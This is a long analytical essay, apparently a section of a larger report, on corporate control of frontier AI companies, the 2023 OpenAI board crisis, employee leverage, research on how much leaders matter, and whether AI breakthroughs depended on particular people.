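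*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority grows over time. Fortune (2026) still described investors as having this power in June. In October, just before the filing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

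The share sale changed who could override the trust. The founders and employees can now do so by voting together, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Neither group can do it alone. Each has a power of 50% on Banzhaf's measure, because its vote matters only when the other group votes yes. The original failsafe existed to protect outside investors, but they would now need the founders for any majority of the general vote, because Class A shares carry at most 49.9% of it. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) had earlier reported that Anthropic wanted staff to have tie-breaking votes on some issues, which fits the employees' role in the override.

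Anthropic's trust is a check on the founders only as long as they lack the support of their staff. Needing that support could be a serious obstacle if the founders wanted to abandon the company's mission, because many employees joined for that mission. It would be a much smaller obstacle if the trustees wanted more caution and the employees, whose savings are largely in company stock, did not.

The trust has also had trouble using its power. In early October, one of its four board seats was still empty after a director resigned in May. By not filling it, the trustees had given up their majority, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties. This casting vote worked like a second vote, so he was decisive in 20 of the 32 ways the other five directors could split, while each of the others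 was decisive in 8 of 32. Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement, so even with a full board, the trust might need someone else's agreement.

### Dismissing a chief executive, stopping a release

Two practical ways to compare companies are to ask who can remove the chief executive and who can overrule a decision to release a model. At almost every company, the board formally has both powers, so it matters a lot who can replace the board.

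At Meta, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg has the power to decide. He holds about 13% of the stock but about 61% of the votes, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement, so directors who dismissed him could expect to lose their seats. Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Reuters report contrasts SpaceX's public offering, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's, which spreads it among seven people.

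Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, control its parent company, Alphabet, but do not run it. Each has roughly a quarter of the votes, and together they have slightly more than half. If all the other shareholders voted as one, any two of the three parties could outvote the third. Each party would then have the same power, casting the deciding vote in 50% of possible cases, even though the other shareholders have almost twice as many votes as either founder. Those shareholders rarely agree, so Page and Brin control the company as long as they agree with each other. Pichai, the chief executive, has a tiny share of the votes and could not resist them.

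OpenAI has no controlling shareholder of this kind. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all of the business's directors. The foundation has no shareholders who could vote out its own directors, so they answer mainly to one another and to the state attorneys general who supervise charities. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for people in that position "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

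| Company | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, most of which the trust elects | The board, though no published rule clearly sends the decision to it |
| OpenAI | The board, all of which the foundation appoints | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, or the board |
| Meta | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace it | The board, with the same limitation |
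| Alphabet | The board, which Page and Brin together control | The board |
| SpaceX (xAI) | The board, but Musk's votes dominate its election | The board, with the same limitation |

OpenAI has the most explicit mechanism for stopping a model's release. A group of staff assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or somebody he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. But under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the Safety and Security Committee may halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which removes one conflict of interest, but the committee still relies on the company for most of its information about a model.

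The power of Anthropic's trust is less clear than some coverage suggests. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic explicitly denies its trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees can act through the directors they choose, and the company must warn them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gives them time to act. Frazier found no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy left such judgments to the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy.

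In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. No charter can settle that in advance, because a board may have the right to stop a model but never use it. Its members may fear losing revenue or rely on management to tell them when something is wrong.

Anthropic's structure differs from Meta's in one important way, which is that the founders elect only three directors. If the trust's four directors dismissed Amodei, he and his co-founders could not vote those four out without the employees' support. Altman also needed employees' support when OpenAI's board dismissed him, although they had no formal vote.

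### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 a non-profit board of six controlled OpenAI. Three members worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were outside directors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

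On Friday 17 November, the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. All four votes were needed because three would not have been a majority. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no further explanation. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over temporarily, and Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

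Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return. The directors looked for a way to carry on without him and discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run both companies. On Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

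On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Sutskever signed the letter and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, Altman and the board reached an agreement under which he returned as chief executive and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Microsoft later received a non-voting board seat, which it gave up in 2024.

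Later accounts have made the directors' motives clearer. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years and said its members had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and setting executives against one another. Much of his material came from Murati. An independent review, which Stokel-Walker summarises, also attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than fears about the safety of OpenAI's products.

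All of these witnesses had taken sides, and Altman's supporters dispute their account. Sutskever's testimony about how he expected employees to react is more useful, because he had nothing to gain from it. He said he had not expected them to cheer the decision, but had not expected them to feel strongly about it either. The four board members who made the decision had undoubted legal authority, but they had misjudged whose cooperation they needed. Sutskever also described the process as rushed and the board as inexperienced.

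The board's power to dismiss Altman was real, and nobody overturned the decision in court. What it lacked was the power to keep a working company afterwards. By Dahl's measure, the directors greatly changed who ran OpenAI on 18 November and hardly changed who ran it a month later. (They did change who sat on the board, though not in the way they intended.)

The credit for the reversal is harder to divide between Microsoft and the staff, because probably neither would have been enough alone. If the staff had not threatened to leave en masse, Microsoft would have gained two executives and OpenAI would have kept its researchers. Microsoft's offer meant that the staff did not have to find new jobs one by one, which would have given each of them more reason to wait and see what colleagues did.

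Employees had several reasons to sign the letter, so it does not prove that 700 people thought Altman irreplaceable. They may have signed out of loyalty to him, fear for the company, anger at an unexplained decision or self-interest. Many were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and its collapse would have cost them a great deal of money. Signing also became easier with every colleague who signed. If the directors had published their reasons on the Friday, they might have kept more of the staff's support.

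OpenAI's restructuring has given the foundation clearer legal rights, but a board that dismissed Altman today would still need people to run the company afterwards. Anthropic's founders run several functions a new chief executive would depend on, including research and the supply of compute, so a board that fell out with all of them would be in a worse position than OpenAI's was in 2023.

### What researchers gain by threatening to leave

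The 2023 revolt worked because OpenAI's researchers were hard to replace and could immediately find work elsewhere. Rivals have paid very large sums for such people, and Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A researcher with an offer like that does not need to fear displeasing a manager, and a company that ignores its best researchers risks losing them to a competitor.

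But an individual researcher has less leverage over what the company does than over their own pay. The company can privately agree to pay a researcher more. Delaying a model may cost it billions of dollars, and it can usually do without one person who demands that. Several hundred people making the same demand would have more leverage, but they would have to agree on what they want, and AI researchers are far more divided over safety than OpenAI's staff were over the prospect of losing Altman.

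Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 show how much individuals can do. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risks surged afterwards, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) quotes him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

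Neither departure visibly changed either company's plans. Their visible influence was on the public. Departing staff are credible critics because they know the company from inside and have often given up a lot of money to speak. Coxon's warning came in the same month that Amodei, Altman and Musk called for the industry to slow down, but the executives had other reasons for doing so, and the timing alone does not show that the resignation influenced them.

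In his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, called on more people to leave. Whether this is good advice depends partly on who would replace them. If a company can replace a safety researcher with someone equally careful, leaving does little harm and frees the researcher to speak. If the replacement is less careful, or the company leaves the post empty, those who remain will have fewer allies when a decision is close. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed, although his personal estimate of the risk of human extinction within a decade is above 10%.

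Safety-minded researchers could also have more influence by resigning together than by leaving a few at a time. A hundred resignations on the same day could delay a model, whereas over two years the company could replace each person who left and would gradually become a place where nobody objects. Bengio's appeal would have the most effect if it led researchers to resign together, but most open appeals to individual conscience lead people to leave a few at a time.

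People who leave an AI company can also change the industry by starting a new one. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI and built a rival with a different structure and products, which is more than most dissenters achieve by staying. They needed investors as well as principles, and their company added another competitor to the AI race.

### When AI does more of the work

All of this leverage depends on the company's need for people, and AI is starting to reduce that need. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to figures from its securities filing that Infobae published in October. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated, using its own models' ratings, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

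Despite these figures, the company still needs people to choose the problems, judge the results and notice when a model has gone wrong. If everybody left, Claude could lead at most about a quarter of the research, and Anthropic's estimate covers work that Claude did under human supervision. Losing any one of these people may even hurt the company more than before, because more work depends on each person's direction.

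With today's tools, the threat of a partial walkout might frighten a board or chief executive much less than it did in 2023. If OpenAI's employees had carried out their threat to leave that year, the directors would have been left with a few dozen people and almost no ability to continue. If all but 50 of a company's 1,000 engineers resigned now, the remaining 50, at 45 times the output of 2024, could produce as much code as 2,250 engineers did then. A small loyal group might keep the products running for months while the company hired replacements.

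The example shouldn't be taken too literally. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, where a few good decisions can matter more than a lot of programming. Rivals also have the same tools, so a company that fell back to its 2024 rate of output after a walkout would quickly lose ground to competitors that had not. A walkout could still do serious damage, though how much now depends more on which people leave than on how many.

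That probably shifts power toward senior researchers and away from everybody else. An engineer whose work Claude can mostly do has little to bargain with, while the few who direct large numbers of AI agents could still halt a project. At Anthropic, several of those few are founders, who already control the general vote. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve its own successors, and the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. If it succeeds, a future board could dismiss a chief executive, or a chief executive could defy the staff, with much less fear of mass resignations. Whether the board or the chief executive gained more would depend on who controlled the models and the compute when the dispute began.

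## How much do individual leaders matter in firms and countries?

The leader effect is the part of an organisation's or country's results that depends on who leads it. It can be small even when a founder controls every vote at a company, because someone else might have run the company in much the same way. Frontier AI companies are too few, and have changed leaders too rarely, to measure the effect there, so the best evidence comes from heads of government, chief executives of ordinary companies and sports coaches.

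Good or bad results under a leader show very little by themselves. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, give the example of Jonathan Schwartz, who was chief executive of the computer maker Sun Microsystems when its share price fell from $27 to $4. He may have run the company badly, but the world financial crisis also struck while he was in charge. Cause and effect can also be reversed. Voters and boards tend to remove leaders after bad years, so a leader with a long and successful record may have kept the job partly through luck. A board that has already decided to expand may hire someone known for buying companies, who then gets credit for an expansion that would have happened anyway.

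### What chance alone produces

Suppose that a country's growth is pure noise from year to year, and that five leaders govern it over 20 years. Some of them will have better averages than others. Researchers often summarise such differences with *R*², the share of the variation that disappears when they compare each year with the average for its leader instead of the average for the whole period. With *n* years of noise and *k* leaders,

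expected *R*² = (*k* − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1) = 4 ÷ 19 ≈ 21%

Who leads the country seems to explain a fifth of the variation in its fortunes, even though no leader had any effect. This happens because each leader's average comes from the same years it is supposed to explain. If 20 leaders served for one year each, every year would match its leader's average exactly and *R*² would be 100%.

A standard statistical correction, adjusted *R*², brings the figure for pure noise back to zero on average. It doesn't work when good and bad years come in runs, as they usually do, because whoever happens to govern during a boom gets credit for all of it. Berry and Fowler shuffled the terms of American mayors at random, so that the names no longer matched the years. The mayors still appeared to explain 61% of the variation in employment growth, and 53% after the correction.

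### Deaths in office

When a leader dies of a heart attack or in a plane crash, the timing normally has nothing to do with the economy. If growth then changes by more than it usually does, the change of leader is the likely reason. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) used 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000. Jones and Olken left out assassinations, since economic trouble can provoke those, and checked that growth in earlier years did not predict the deaths. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the average in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

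Growth would have changed somewhat even without a new leader. In these countries it typically varied by about 6 percentage points from year to year. An average over five independent years varies by 6 ÷ √5 = 2.7 points, and the difference between two such averages varies by √(2.7² + 2.7²) = 3.8 points. Squaring the last figure gives a variance of about 14.4. Jones and Olken found that the variance of the actual changes was 31% higher than chance would produce, an excess of about 4.5. If the outgoing and incoming leaders each account for half of the excess, the standard deviation of one leader's effect is √2.25, or 1.5 points. A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, which would make a country nearly 8% richer after five years than it would otherwise have been.

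Jones and Olken found that growth rose after some leaders' deaths and fell after others, with an average change of almost exactly zero. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after his death, but growth hardly changed after many of the 57 deaths. The results are good, though not overwhelming, evidence that leaders affect growth. If leaders made no difference, changes as large as those across the 57 deaths would still occur between 2% and 6% of the time, depending on the statistical test.

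The effect appeared mainly in autocracies. After the deaths of 29 autocrats, growth changed enough to imply an effect of 2.1 percentage points a year. After the deaths of 22 democratic leaders, growth changed no more than expected by chance, though 22 deaths are too few to rule out a modest effect. Among the autocrats, the effect was strongest in countries without political parties or a legislature. Parties and legislatures can block a leader's plans and ensure that the next leader resembles the last.

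Even a ruler with few constraints may affect some outcomes a great deal and others hardly at all. Jones and Olken found that inflation changed noticeably after autocrats died, but they found no convincing evidence of changes in government spending, trade or armed conflict.

### Shuffling the leaders

Deaths in office are rare, so Berry and Fowler developed a method that uses every leader. They calculate *R*² with the leaders' real terms. Then they shuffle the order in which each country's leaders served many times, without splitting any term or changing its length, and recalculate *R*² each time. Luck and long booms inflate the real and shuffled figures equally, so the real figure is evidence that leaders matter only if it is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

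| Leaders and outcome | *R*² with real terms | Average *R*² with shuffled terms | Share of shuffles with a higher *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| World leaders, economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| – in countries that were always autocracies | 17.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% |
| – in countries that changed system | 27.8% | 24.0% | 0.6% |
| – in countries that were always democracies | 38.9% | 39.1% | 50.6% |
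| US mayors, employment | 60.8% | 60.6% | 42.9% |
| US chief executives, return on assets | 13.6% | 14.7% | 41.1% |
| US professional basketball coaches, games won | 41.5% | 31.5% | Under 0.1% |

The three-point gap for world leaders understates their effect, because a shuffled term often overlaps with the real one and captures some of the leader's effect. Berry and Fowler use simulations to allow for this and estimate that leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. That again implies that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The agreement between two quite different methods is reassuring, although they draw on many of the same countries and years.

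American governors fall somewhere in between. Berry and Fowler found that they affected state revenue and property crime, but not incomes or employment.

Berry and Fowler found almost no evidence that chief executives affect company outcomes. They tested nine outcomes in nearly 600 large American companies, and only one, the amount of cash a company held, passed the usual 5% significance threshold. If executives had no effect and the nine tests were independent, there would still be a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) that at least one would pass.

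Chief executives may still have an effect. In Berry and Fowler's simulations, their shuffling test reliably detects leader effects that explain 15% of the variation in an outcome, but often misses those that explain 5%. Bris and Zargari estimate that chief executives explain only about 2% of the variability in stock returns, according to Board Agenda (2021). The test could easily miss an effect that small, but the effect could still be worth a lot of money. If a company's annual return has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, a chief executive one standard deviation above average would add √0.02 × 40, or nearly 6 points a year.

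Berry and Fowler also point out that their test measures differences between leaders. If boards are good at hiring, most chief executives will be about equally capable and the test will find no effect, but handing the company to a random member of the public could still ruin it. The same may be true of democracies, if elections tend to produce leaders of similar quality. In that case, replacing a leader with a likely successor would change little, even though the job itself matters a great deal.

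### The case for chief executives

Other researchers have found clearer effects in companies. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed about 500 senior managers who moved between large American firms. If a manager borrows heavily at one firm and then does the same at the next, the borrowing is probably due to the manager. Adding managers' identities to the statistical models increased adjusted *R*² by more than four percentage points on average, and by about 11 points for the number of acquisitions. Policies generally changed after a manager arrived, which counts against boards having already begun the changes.

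Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured cause and effect, since firms choose their managers deliberately. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, repeated their analysis and generally found weaker effects. When they randomised which periods managers had spent at their firms, the results were generally as strong as with the real data, so the method can't show that managers cause the effects it finds.

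Danish records provide better evidence. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2010), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, identified 6,753 deaths of chief executives and their close relatives, including 1,015 of the executives themselves. A firm's operating profit as a percentage of its assets, compared with its industry, fell by about 1.7 percentage points after its chief executive died, a large drop for firms that had been earning about 8%. It fell by 0.7 points after the death of a chief executive's close relative. Deaths of board members and their families had no reliable effect.

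The relatives' deaths are especially informative because the same person stays in charge but has less attention to give the firm. Some of the relatives might have worked there, so the researchers looked separately at children who died before age 16, and found that profitability fell by 2.4 points after those deaths. In a later study with the same title, *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020), they found that profitability and investment also fell when chief executives went into hospital, whereas hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect on performance.

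These findings are compatible with Berry and Fowler's because Berry and Fowler looked for lasting differences between leaders, while the Danish studies measured what happens when a firm loses its chief executive or the chief executive is distracted. Firms do worse on average in both cases, but that could happen even if every chief executive were equally good, since a firm needs somebody to make decisions and a successor needs time to learn the job. The declines in the 2010 study had mostly disappeared after about three years, as one would expect from a temporary disruption.

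Averages can also hide large effects in opposite directions. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) examines 152 sudden deaths of chief executives at American listed companies. Share prices fell by an average of only 1% relative to the market over four days, but they fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. That range is about twice as wide as in normal trading. Profits also changed little on average but varied unusually widely.

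Investors can be wrong about how much a leader matters, but their reactions here had some predictive value. Over the next three years, companies with the worst third of share-price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar firms, while those with the best third failed 5.7 points less often.

Company size seems to explain part of the disagreement. In Jenter and colleagues' sample, share prices fell by nearly 7% after deaths at the smallest third of companies, and showed no clear change at the largest third. The chief executive of a small company can be involved in most of what it does. Berry and Fowler studied large companies, while the hospital study covered nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized ones, according to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen taught. In 2010, Bennedsen and colleagues found declines in firms of every size, but even the largest fifth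 of Danish firms would include many small by American standards.

In the hospital study, leaders had larger effects in family-controlled firms, growing firms and industries that depend heavily on skilled staff. Frontier AI companies are growing quickly and depend on scarce researchers, and founders control several of them. But they are also enormous, which suggests a smaller effect.

### Too much credit, too much blame

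Even where leaders matter in general, it is very hard to tell which ones made a difference. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) tried to estimate each national leader's contribution to economic growth since 1950. Of about 650 leaders who had served at least three years and had complete growth data, it could confidently distinguish only about 45 from an average leader. Those 45 included both famous and little-known leaders.

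Average growth in office is a poor measure of a leader's contribution. In simulations where Easterly and Pennings knew each leader's true contribution, estimates based on average growth had larger errors than assuming that all leaders were equally good. Their own method divides the gap between actual and expected growth by about six, so if a country grew 3 percentage points faster than expected under a president, the best guess is that the president contributed about half a point.

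A good first season can be misleading evidence of a coach's ability. Adam Walsh, who took over the Rams in 1945, had the best first season of any American professional football coach. When Berry and Fowler simulated leagues in which coaches made no difference, at least one coach did as well as Walsh 62% of the time. Walsh's next season was mediocre, and he never coached professionally again. Luck is a much less likely explanation for Bill Belichick's 17 seasons with the New England Patriots, because only 5 of 10,000 simulated leagues produced such a record. Berry and Fowler needed five seasons of results before they could say with confidence that any coach was better than average.

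Most AI leaders have short track records, which makes it hard to separate skill from luck. People also tend to discuss the executives whose companies succeeded and rarely remember those who made similar bets and failed. With enough founders, a few will look like visionaries by luck alone. A chief executive may also get credit for researchers' work, just as presidents get credit for the work of finance ministers and central bankers. The same problems arise with blame. An executive whose company releases a harmful product may have made a reckless choice that others would have avoided, or may have done what nearly anyone in the job would have done.

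Leaders can matter even when their individual contributions are hard to see, and they may have the most influence where outsiders are least able to judge it. Easterly and Pennings agree with Jones and Olken that the quality of leaders varies more in autocracies. But growth is also much more erratic there, so autocrats are no easier to tell apart than democratic leaders.

### Are founders like autocrats?

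A founder whom nobody can dismiss is somewhat like a ruler who faces no parties or legislature. If Jones and Olken's result carries over to companies, a founder-controlled AI company's behaviour should depend more on its leader than that of a company with a strong board. This is only a hypothesis, since none of these studies covers frontier AI companies.

There is some evidence from ordinary companies that individual leaders matter. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, found that stock returns varied more at firms whose chief executives had more power. They counted a chief executive as powerful if that person was a founder, held several top titles or was the only insider on the board. The greater variability could be partly because founders often run young companies in risky businesses. The same economists point out in *Understanding the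 Relationship between Founder-CEOs and Firm Performance* (2005) that performance also affects which founders keep their jobs.

Jenter and colleagues' results for founders also fit the hypothesis. Share prices fell by an average of 5.9% when founders under 59 died suddenly, and rose by 7.0% when founders over 65 did. Both groups were small, but the rise suggests that investors thought the company would be better off under someone else and that the board had been unable or unwilling to replace the founder. A founder with secure control can stay too long, as an autocrat can.

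There is also a theoretical reason to expect leaders to have large effects in AI. Dessein and Santos (2021) argue in *Managerial Style and Attention* that managers in complex environments focus their limited attention in ways that magnify small differences in expertise. Two executives with slightly different backgrounds could therefore take similar companies in very different directions. AI development is complex, but nobody has tested the theory on it.

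The comparison has serious weaknesses. An autocrat commands the police and writes the laws, and most citizens can't easily move to another country. A founder has to obey laws that other people wrote, and customers and staff can leave, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. These outside checks remain even if a founder removes the ones inside the company.

The comparison with autocracies also fits some AI companies better than others. It fits Meta best, where Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders. At Anthropic, a founder needs the support of at least three others to direct their joint vote. That is more like an autocracy with a ruling party, and Jones and Olken found no effect in autocracies that had parties. The comparison hardly applies to OpenAI, which has no controlling shareholder.

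Jones and Olken measured how rulers affected their own countries, and the equivalent for AI would be how founders affect their own companies. Even if the two cases were closely alike, the findings would not show that founders determine the course of AI. A founder might decide how much a company spends on safety, or whether it publishes its models, without changing how fast the industry as a whole advances.

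If the hypothesis is right, founder control should make a company's behaviour less predictable, and that behaviour could be better or worse than under a strong board. Jones and Olken similarly argue that democratic institutions might have prevented Samora Machel's disastrous economic policies in Mozambique but might also have held back Deng Xiaoping's successful ones in China.

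## Would AI have developed differently without particular people?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any single inventor, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* If that is true of AI, even a founder whom nobody can fire may have little effect on the technology itself.

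In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries made independently by more than one person, and that those made by only one person need special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes his example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries stayed unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. Merton (1963) found that lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all pointed out the pattern of multiple discovery over a century and a half.

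The law professor Mark Lemley applies the argument to famous inventions in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011). Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their claims to the telephone on the same day. At least eight people, including Robert Fulton, developed steamboats. Others had already developed the light bulb when Thomas Edison found a better filament for it. Lemley also cites evidence that 90 to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against people who came up with the invention independently. He expects independent invention to be common because cheaper components or new demand reach many inventors at once, and because each step in a long process tends to follow from the one before, whoever takes it.

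Howells and Katznelson accused Lemley of neglecting critical facts. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), he said his only point was that inventors build on one another's work and race against each other. The critics replied on IPWatchdog (2011) that they objected to how he had handled his sources.

Even a reliable list of examples can't show how common multiple discovery is, as an essay on the blog (Roughly) Daily points out. The 148 cases would be most of the total if there were 200 important inventions, but under 2% if there were 10,000. But the lists probably leave out many near misses, because a scientist who learns that a rival has succeeded often drops the project and publishes nothing.

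Even a replaceable inventor can affect what happens next. Somebody else would have flown without the Wright brothers, and rivals soon built better aeroplanes than theirs, but Lemley says the Wrights held these rivals back for more than a decade with patent lawsuits.

### How long a missing team would delay a discovery

Suppose that *k* teams are independently trying to make the same discovery, and that each has a constant chance rate of *r* per year. With *r* = 0.25, a team working alone would need four years on average. With *k* teams,

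expected wait = 1 ÷ (*kr*)

extra wait if one team disappears = 1 ÷ ((*k* − 1)*r*) − 1 ÷ (*kr*) = 1 ÷ (*k*(*k* − 1)*r*)

If there are four teams and *r* is 0.25, the average wait is one year, and losing a team adds four months. With two teams, the wait is two years, and losing one adds two more. With ten teams, losing one adds only 16 days. If only one team is trying, losing it means the discovery never comes.

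These averages include cases in which the missing team would have lost the race anyway. People usually ask about the winner, which can make a considerable difference even in a fairly crowded field. If the winner of a four-team race had never existed, the other three teams would have needed another 1 ÷ (3 × 0.25) years, or 16 months, on average. Each team wins a quarter of the time, and a quarter of 16 months is the four months above.

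The model gives every team the same rate. If one team instead has a rate of 0.7 a year and three others have 0.1 each, the average wait is still a year, but losing the strong team adds 28 months and losing a weak one adds about 40 days. The model also assumes that all the teams are looking for the same thing. If a different team succeeded first, it might find a different method and take the field in another direction.

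Real teams don't work independently. They read the same papers, hire each other's staff and wait for the same chips. When a new chip makes a discovery feasible, every team's rate of discovery may jump at once, which makes each team matter less. When one team disappears, the others may speed up or slow down.

### What happens after a star scientist dies

There is good evidence on how colleagues respond to the death of a leading scientist, though it comes from medicine and biology. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly. Using 5,267 pairs of an eminent scientist and a coauthor, it compared these scientists' coauthors with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who had lived. After the deaths, the coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

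Coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's lost the most. Those whose star was well connected at the main funding agency lost no more than the others, so losing the star's ideas probably hurt coauthors more than losing the star's patronage.

However, a star scientist's death can reduce their collaborators' output without reducing the field's. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) followed 3,076 narrow subfields after the deaths of 452 star scientists and compared them with 31,142 subfields whose stars had survived. Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by 5.2%, though that increase could be due to chance.

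The newcomers came mostly from other fields, and much of their work was unusually influential. The number of outsiders' papers that ranked among the most cited 1% rose by 38%. Most of the growth came from papers that did not cite the star. The researchers found little sign that stars had used their control of grants or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a star in the star's own field.

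These stars were replaceable in the sense that their fields produced at least as much without them, but not in Merton's stronger sense, because other people did different work. A dominant scientist can apparently hold back alternatives just by being dominant.

It's harder to say whether the same would happen in AI. Azoulay and his co-authors warn against applying the 2019 result to fields such as particle physics, where expensive equipment concentrates research in a few large teams. Frontier AI is closer to particle physics than to a typical medical subfield, because an outsider with a new idea also needs enough compute to test it at scale.

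### Five turning points in AI

| Turning point | Who else was close | Time until a rival matched it | What the people involved probably changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012 (University of Toronto) | Neural-network groups in Lugano and New York | About a year | Timing, by a year or two, and who led |
| The transformer, June 2017 (Google) | Facebook, with a different fast design | A year, using Google's published design | Direction, and perhaps timing by years |
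| GPT-3, May 2020 (OpenAI) | Microsoft and Google | 11 months | Timing, by about a year, and who led |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 (OpenAI) | Google and Anthropic | Under four months | Mainly who led |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 (OpenAI) | Google and DeepSeek | About four months | Timing, by months |

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest for programs that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. At that pace, reaching 15.3% would have taken more than four years from 2011.

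But somebody else might well have entered a neural network. Dan Cireșan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano had already trained similar networks on graphics chips, and in 2011 theirs beat people at recognising traffic signs. Several teams improved on the Toronto result in the 2013 contest, but they had the Toronto paper to learn from. Without it, a similar result would probably have taken more than another year. The three researchers' later careers may have mattered just as much. Google bought their company in 2013, and Sutskever later left Google to help start OpenAI.

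### Large ideas and the compute to use them

The transformer is the neural-network design inside nearly all current language models. Its main predecessor, the LSTM, processes text one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words in a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Other researchers already had parts of the idea. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had introduced attention, the method of comparison, in 2014, and Facebook published a fast translation model without an LSTM a month before Google's paper on the transformer.

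Nobody else seems to have been about to publish the transformer design when Google did. OpenAI used it for the first GPT model within a year, but only because Google had described it publicly. Once the design was public, nobody had a reason to keep searching for it independently, so there is no way to observe how long that search would have taken.

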